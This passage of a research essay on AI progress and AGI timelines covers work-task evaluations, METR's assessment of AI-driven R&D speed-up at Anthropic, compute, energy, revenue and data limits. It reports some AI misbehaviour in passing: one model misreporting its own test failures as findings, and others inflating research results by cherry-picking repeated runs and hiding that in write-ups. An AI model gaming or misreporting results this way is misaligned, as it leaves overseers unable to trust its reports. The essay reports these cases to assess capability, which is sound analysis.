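Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. In October, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

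Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. They would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the standards the models failed to meet may be the difficult ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have left anyone who trusted the report worse off than if they had no report.

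The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many of Epoch AI's charts as examples. But it could make a basic chart well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in daily work.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with the two models that lead its index of benchmark scores, and four others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The eleven tasks are a small sample and come from one organisation, where people do unusually analytical work. But such work should be easier for AI than the work in many offices, so the failures are good evidence that record benchmark scores do not yet translate into finished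 work.

### More than 6,000 job tasks

The broadest test comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Labor Department's list of what workers do in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They tested 6,648 of these tasks, all at least partly text-based. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, and five of 41 models attempted every example.

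People with experience of the job then judged how a manager would rate each answer on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient" and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The most quoted success rates use a score of 7 as the threshold, a standard many employers would not accept from their staff.

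Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it keeps halving every two and a half years, it would fall from 30% in autumn 2025 to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in autumn 2030. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend for tasks of different lengths and project success rates in 2030 of 88–97% for minimally sufficient work, 85–96% for average work and 78–91% for superior work. They call this an upper bound because it assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace, while chips and algorithms may improve more slowly. But the projection could be too low if AI research speeds up.

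Task length affects success much less in the MIT data than on METR's software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on METR's tasks fell from 80% to 50% as tasks became six times longer, while in the MIT data a tenfold increase in length lowers success by less than seven percentage points. Xinzhiyuan reports that length is also a poor guide to difficulty on the Remote Labor Index. These results make it harder to use METR's time horizon to predict when AI will take over ordinary jobs.

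Models' success rate in the study rose by only about ten percentage points in 15 months, yet the length of task they complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Because success hardly depends on task length in this study, a small improvement at every length translates into an enormous increase in the length completed at a given rate. The result is therefore easy to misread as faster progress than METR's doubling time of four months.

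Some of the flatness may come from the ratings. If experienced workers often disagree about whether an answer is good enough, that randomness will make easy and hard tasks look more alike than they are. The study also tested written answers to self-contained tasks, which is easier than doing a job where the worker has to find out what is needed. On the other hand, the newest models it tested date from 2025, before the largest gains on the Remote Labor Index.

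### Physical work

None of these tests covers physical work. The MIT study left out purely physical tasks, so its highest success rate, 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (compared with about 50% in law), is not evidence that AI could carry out a repair. The current evidence on robots is mostly expert judgement. Erdil's forecast about folding laundry implies that even simple household work is still beyond robots, and LeCun's example of self-driving cars also suggests that AI cannot yet handle everyday physical tasks. Robots also can't practise as easily as a program can retry a proof, because each real attempt takes time and may break something. Slow progress in robotics would delay the survey milestones that include every task or every occupation, but not TED-AI or the LEAP panel's AGI, which exclude physical work.

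### Why the wider economy has changed so little

Output per hour is not rising unusually fast, which suggests that AI is not yet doing a large share of people's work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

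This figure rules out a very large effect so far, but it cannot show why the effect is small. AI may not be good enough at most work, or it may be good enough while firms are slow to use it, as people who think institutions set the pace would expect. The overall saving in working hours is roughly the share of work AI can help with, multiplied by the time it saves there and by the share of the economy that uses it. Two very different situations can give the same answer (the numbers are invented):

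| Situation | Work AI can help with | Time saved on that work | Share of firms using AI | Hours saved overall | Hours saved in a firm using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, widely used | 10% | 25% | 80% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Strong AI, rarely used | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 20% |

Either would raise output per hour by about 2% in total. Spread over two years, that is about one percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the economy's normal ups and downs.

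The last column shows where to look. The limit is AI's ability if firms that use it heavily save only a little time, and adoption if they save a lot but few others have followed. Comparing these firms with others could mislead, because well-run firms may both adopt AI earlier and grow faster anyway. A large company could avoid this problem by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams first. Knowing what share of AI's work people use without correcting it would also help, since Hong and colleagues think AI has little effect on a task until its work no longer needs fixing.

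Freelance markets are also a good place to look, because a client can switch to AI without changing any rules or reorganising a department. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

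When those data end, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was at most about 4%, so agents completing whole projects can hardly explain the change. More likely, clients were using AI for parts of the work, or AI had made cheaper freelancers good enough. Demand has also moved towards new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

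Data from the months after agents passed 40% on the Remote Labor Index will be the most informative. If clients stop hiring freelancers for animation or data analysis while employment in ordinary firms barely changes, slow adoption is the better explanation for the weak productivity figures. If clients keep hiring freelancers even where an agent costs a quarter as much, the index probably overstates what AI can do for them.

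## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is making any profession much faster, it should be AI research, because much of the work is programming and AI companies can use their new models immediately. Forecasts that general AI is near depend on this speedup more than on anything else, because they assume a feedback loop in which AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it.

### When the loop gains speed

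A loop of this kind can also slow down. Suppose AI does all the research at a company that never buys another chip. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the company does twice as much research each month. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. If it takes exactly twice as much, the doubled workforce needs the same time and progress stays steady. If it takes less, progress speeds up, and if it takes more, progress slows down.

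People who model the loop sum this up in a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The loop gains speed without extra hardware only if r is greater than 1, so each doubling of research effort has to more than double the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next few go as follows:

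| r | Research each doubling takes, compared with the last | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as much | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

If r is 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 29 months. That is impossible, so the loop would eventually reach a physical limit, but the software could improve enormously first. If r is 0.7, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

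Real companies differ from this example in two ways. People still do much of the research, so better AI multiplies only part of the workforce. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses, twice as many researchers with the same computing power make only 41% more progress, or half a doubling. The threshold for r would then be 2 instead of 1, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

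### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

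Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's own data underrated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies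 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models makes this much harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

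In METR's account, AI mostly helped people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

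As a result, readers can examine the 1.9 figure but have to trust METR on the 80% figure and on its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers that finding significant despite the limits of the evidence.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, the risk report that the company published in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one below twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's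 early-warning threshold.

### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues combine METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, the figure behind their forecasts for 2027. Two simple calculations give this result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times what it was. If the causes instead multiply each other, as they would if AI made each researcher more productive while hiring added researchers, AI's part of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

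The result depends on two guesses, how much progress has sped up and AI's share of that speed-up. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up puts the speed-up from AI between 1.2 and 2.4. If the pace of progress has doubled but AI's share is only 50%, the speed-up from AI is 1.4.

AI might account for much less than half of the acceleration. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Each company has doubled its pace once, and the overall frontier is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning training a year later.

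METR's account of late 2025 is compatible with this, since METR thinks other factors mattered a lot then. But METR disagrees about what is keeping the pace high now. It saw Anthropic's separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it was much better placed than an outsider to judge, though it cannot publish the evidence that persuaded it.

If Anthropic's pace rose because of a late boost from reasoning training, it should stay near its new level or fall back in 2027. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and OpenAI's should rise similarly.

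### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A rough calculation shows what such rates are worth. Suppose each task takes a person three hours. The researcher always tries an agent first, spends half an hour checking its work, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed:

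| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 25% (code that serves models) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

At a 23% success rate, checking uses up most of the time saved. Doubling the success rate turns a negligible gain into a useful one, so the benefit can grow suddenly even if the agents improve steadily. The half-hour for checking is an assumption, and a researcher who had to check every line would gain much less. In practice, researchers can give agents only tasks the agents are good at, and a failed attempt may still contain something useful.

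The agents are expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000. OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development".

### Trials that AI has made harder to run

The obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up programmers is to let them use it on some tasks, ban it on others and compare the times. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. In August 2025 it began a larger trial with newer tools and found that they sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) says the true figure is probably higher.

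By then many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes four of them five times faster but does nothing for the rest. The true speed-up is 1.47 times. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.13 times. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it. The trial is good evidence that AI was not giving these developers a fivefold speed-up across all their work in 2025, but poor evidence about how useful it is now.

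METR has since tried two other methods. In a February 2026 study, it took 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding agent and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The estimates imply that AI made those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, but they are a model's guesses and leave out everything staff did without the agent.

The newer method gives everyone AI and varies the model. This avoids the problem that spoiled the earlier trial, because nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic released the two models about four months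 apart, so if the result held for research in general, uplift would be growing very quickly. But this was one small pilot, and its task had a single number to improve, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to wunan, who doubted the figures. A later survey found an average of 4x. By October 2026 staff estimated about 12x, but that figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

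People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and METR's earlier research has shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about this. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who understand exactly what "uplift" means, even if they are not a representative sample. Its author would substantially shorten their timelines if uplift were much higher than they expected.

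The growth in these answers may be more reliable than the answers themselves. If staff always claimed three times their real gain, an increase from 4 to 12 would still mean the real gain had tripled. However, the questions and the people answering them changed between surveys, so some of the increase may not be real.

### How a twelvefold speed-up can double progress

Even if the staff are right, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. Under Cotra's square-root formula, 12 times as much research labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast. If software used to supply half of progress and growth in computing power the other half, overall progress would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.5, or about 2.2, times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the formula and the polls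 are too rough for the match to confirm it.

Some of the twelvefold gain may also be in work that matters little. METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately about how much less time tasks take (speed) and how much more useful work people produce (value). Speed can rise more than value because people start doing tasks that AI makes easy but that were not worth doing before.

The same problem affects measures of how much code a company writes. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) suggests that AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. AI may also use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task. If a programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a week still produces them and adds 7,000 lines worth a tenth as much each, the amount of code grows eightfold but its value grows only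 1.7-fold.

Kwa guesses that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research, while Cotra's figure is around ten. Much of the difference seems to come from their considering different kinds of progress. Under the square-root formula, doubling software progress alone takes a fourfold productivity gain, which is close to Kwa's guess, while Cotra's figure is for doubling AI progress as a whole. So when a company reports a fourfold uplift, progress may have doubled or risen by much less.

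### Asking AI to invent a training method

AI can help researchers much more easily than it can replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project, from first idea to finished method. The test compares AI's work with that in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

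Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new training method that improved on a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains due to luck, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

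Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Random variation alone will typically put the best of ten identical runs about one and a half standard deviations above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company would need a person to check each such result before trusting it, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

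Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Having ideas therefore cannot be the only difficulty, since these models also struggled to make an idea work that they probably already knew.

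The comparison with SDPO is demanding because researchers publish the ideas that succeed. A human team given one attempt and the same computing power might also have produced nothing as good. The test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The result does not contradict METR, which found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's human researchers but did not find that it could do the research without them.

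### Whether the loop has passed its threshold

Tom Davidson, who models the feedback loop, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before METR's assessment (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on three links in the loop.

Davidson thinks the evidence is strong for the first link, from better models to more research labour, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. The second link requires the extra labour to produce more research even though computing power grows no faster. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without being held back by computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck, but the limit could still appear later. Anthropic's speedup also leaves open Erdil's point that some new methods may work only in larger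 models. Davidson thinks the last link, from more research to better models, is slightly stronger than he used to believe.

The loop's overall strength is the product of its three links, and the loop speeds up if that product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If each doubling of software efficiency adds two doublings of research labour, each doubling of labour adds half a doubling of research, and each doubling of research adds 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the product is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. If the shortage of computing power cuts the middle figure to 0.3, the product falls to 0.9. Nobody outside the companies can measure any of these numbers well. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout METR's assessment, so Anthropic's faster progress does not show what the loop would do with a fixed supply of chips.

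Davidson is unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues are. But he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop stayed below the threshold for an explosion. At that pace, if general AI were 15 years of ordinary progress away when the research was automated, it would arrive in five to eight years.

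## Whether computing power, money and policy will let the pace continue

A forecast that extends a past trend assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing at the same rate. METR's time horizon and the ECI rose while AI companies used several times as much computation to train each generation of models as the last. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power some of the better evidence forecasters have, because they follow from the economics of making chips and from investors risking their own money. Forecasting models based on those trends tend to put general AI in the 2030s. These forecasts will be wrong if chips, electricity, money or data run short, or if companies or governments choose to slow down.

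### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. It also reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since 2022, or about 3.3-fold a year.

A newer estimate is lower. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. The seven-month figure covers all the chips in use and the nine-month figure only new ones, but if sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will eventually settle there too. The difference adds up quickly:

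| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 116-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |

Suppose computing power doubled every 14 months instead of every seven. If computing power accounts for half of AI progress and better software for the other half, progress would slow by a quarter. METR's time horizon would double every 5.3 months instead of every four, and AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in about December 2028 instead of April 2028. If computing power accounted for all of the progress, the date would move to March 2030. The real delay could fall in between, because researchers also need chips to find better software.

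Leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% in mid-2028 and about 80% by the end of 2030. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the world's.

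### Electricity, memory and grid connections

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects that they will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had earlier projected 950, about 3% of the world's electricity.

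The world can generate that much electricity, but delivering it quickly to a few places is difficult. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Planning rules and power lines change much more slowly. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites would together need around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at peak times, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026).

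The IEA expects that companies will never build some of these projects. Many American developers want to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but only about a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building. Those projects also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce. Chip makers also face shortages of advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and of the fast memory that AI chips need. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

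The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. It is unclear whether that is enough to sustain the current pace. OpenAI's computing power per unit of power capacity has been growing by about a third a year. At that rate, 25% more electricity would support only 1.7 times as much computing power each year, slightly slower than doubling every 14 months. But in 2025 the world's AI computing power tripled while AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity. If chips kept improving that much, 25% more electricity would support 2.5-fold growth a year, which is the current rate for new chips. The figures cover different sets of machines, so neither calculation is exact.

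Companies are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A slowdown in chip supply would therefore not slow the use of AI by the same amount.

### Whether revenue can pay for the chips

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), Wiblin put the industry's investment for the year at perhaps $600 billion. Because chips last only a few years, he reckoned the data centres would have to earn about $600 billion a year in revenue to give investors a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for over $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, about a third of that.

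The target is also moving. Bank of America expects spending on data centres to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026), which is growth of 45% a year. If the revenue needed grows at that rate too, the time it takes to catch up depends on how fast sales grow:

| Revenue needed now | If revenue doubles every year | If revenue triples every year |
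|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| $1 trillion | 5 years | 2.2 years |

This is a rough guide, since other companies also sell AI and some of these data centres run things like advertising systems. Revenue was growing much faster than either rate in the first half of 2026, and earlier forecasts were too low, but growth that fast cannot last long. Demand looked strong in July, when renting an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December, even though much better chips were on sale. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year.

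Until AI revenue catches up with spending, the money has to come from elsewhere. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. A fall in investors' confidence could therefore slow construction even if the models kept improving.

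A harder limit appears once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that for these companies to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual investment to $16 trillion in 2031, or about 15% of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

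It doesn't predict that progress will stop suddenly, though. Suppose spending stopped growing after a year in which total computing capacity tripled, each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, and nobody retired any chips. Capacity would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

### What can replace human text

More money will not get developers much more human writing to train on. Epoch AI has estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of text are good enough for training, and that developers will have used them all sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*. LeCun's figure for public text was about a tenth of that, so the size of the supply is uncertain.

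A common rule in pretraining is to enlarge the network and its data in the same proportion, so the data grows with the square root of the computation. Under that rule, a 15-fold increase in data, from 20 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, goes with 225 times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that takes a little over three years.

Developers have found two partial substitutes. One is synthetic text, which models write or rewrite for other models to learn from. In the study that Patel commissioned, synthetic text and better filtering accounted for most of the improvement in training data. The leading companies rarely publish how much of their data is synthetic.

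The other substitute for human text is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for why coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 than more data, computing power and training of this kind. In mathematics and programming, models can now keep improving without much new human text. In work that a computer cannot grade, people still have to supply examples or judge the results, so reinforcement learning has replaced much less. It also starts from a model that has learned language and most of its facts from human writing. Both substitutes use a lot of computation, so a shortage of text makes companies depend even more on chips.

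### Why the yearly chance may fall after 2030

Many forecasters think that if general AI, or a milestone leading to it, has not been reached by the start of a given year, the chance of reaching it that year is higher before about 2030 than after. This is a stronger claim than saying the forecast has a long tail, since even a constant 10% chance each year produces one.

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder by Lifland and colleagues show the pattern. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, so the chance that it had not arrived fell from 90% to 50% in 2.6 years. That implies a yearly chance of 1 − (0.5/0.9)^(1/2.6), or about 20%. The same calculation for the other dates gives:

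| Forecaster | Yearly chance between the 10% and 50% dates | Yearly chance between the 50% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 20% (June 2027 to January 2030) | 4% (January 2030 to October 2070) |
| Halstead | 25% (January 2027 to January 2029) | 7% (January 2029 to January 2050) |
| Kokotajlo | 51% (January to November 2027) | 49% (November 2027 to April 2030) |

Kokotajlo's chance hardly falls, because his 90% date comes before growth in computing power would have slowed much.

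One reason to expect the yearly chance of reaching general AI to fall is that nobody knows how much computing power it needs, so slower growth in computing power would lower that chance. If each doubling has a 5% chance of being enough, a doubling every seven months gives an 8.4% chance a year, and one every 14 months gives 4.3%. Money and research staff probably can't keep growing at their present rates either. Another reason is that if companies had 40 times as much computing power in 2030 and still had no Automated Coder, they would probably lack something that more chips don't supply.

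This reasoning fails if AI itself removes the limits, either by making the economy grow fast enough to pay for more chips or by improving software so quickly that chips matter less. It also fails if general AI depends on a new idea that could come at any time, because its chance of arriving in any given year would then stay about the same. The IEA thinks today's investment in energy equipment and chip factories could lead to faster growth after 2030 than its central projection. A financial slump before 2030, followed by a recovery, would also shift some of the chance of general AI to later years.

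Forecasters who expect general AI much later do not expect the yearly chance of its arrival to peak before 2030. The median LEAP expert's answers imply a chance of roughly 1.7% a year until 2039 and a little under 3% a year from then until 2065.

### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but many people inside AI companies want the option to slow it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg.

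The signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They argue that competition keeps any company or country from slowing alone, and the world has no means of slowing together. Sutskever added that the idea works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms for a joint slowdown before the government gets involved. Because people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures doesn't measure what most staff think. But support from so many senior people makes a slowdown more plausible than if only outside critics were calling for one.

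A one-year pause in training frontier models might delay general AI by less than a year. If chip makers kept working during the pause, AI companies would have perhaps 2.5 times as much computing power when they resumed, and could make up some of the lost time. A pause that also covered chip production or research on training methods would cause a longer delay.

### When companies keep their best models to themselves

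AI companies already use some models they have not released. Alpöge, for example, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal Claude models. A company that considered its strongest model too dangerous to sell could keep it for its own researchers.

A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, so research does not necessarily slow. But the company loses sales, and therefore some of the money for new data centres.

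Holding back models also makes progress harder to measure from outside. If the best internal models were always six months ahead of the public ones, public scores would be too low but would rise at the right speed. If the lead grew from three months to nine over a year, public models would show only six months' progress. At the recent trend, the ECI would rise by seven points instead of 14, and progress would seem to have halved even though its pace had not changed. The ECI would then jump when a company released the models it had held back. This is already a practical problem, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when it included unreleased models.

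A company that withholds its models could have an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher without outsiders knowing, unless it announced the system or gave evaluators such as METR access. The LEAP panel, however, counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, so a company could withhold a system that met every other condition for years without reaching that milestone.

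## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Every predicted date for general AI depends partly on the forecaster's judgement about which trends will continue. For most of the field's history, forecasters expected too much progress too soon, but since early 2025 most have expected too little.

### Predictions that came too early

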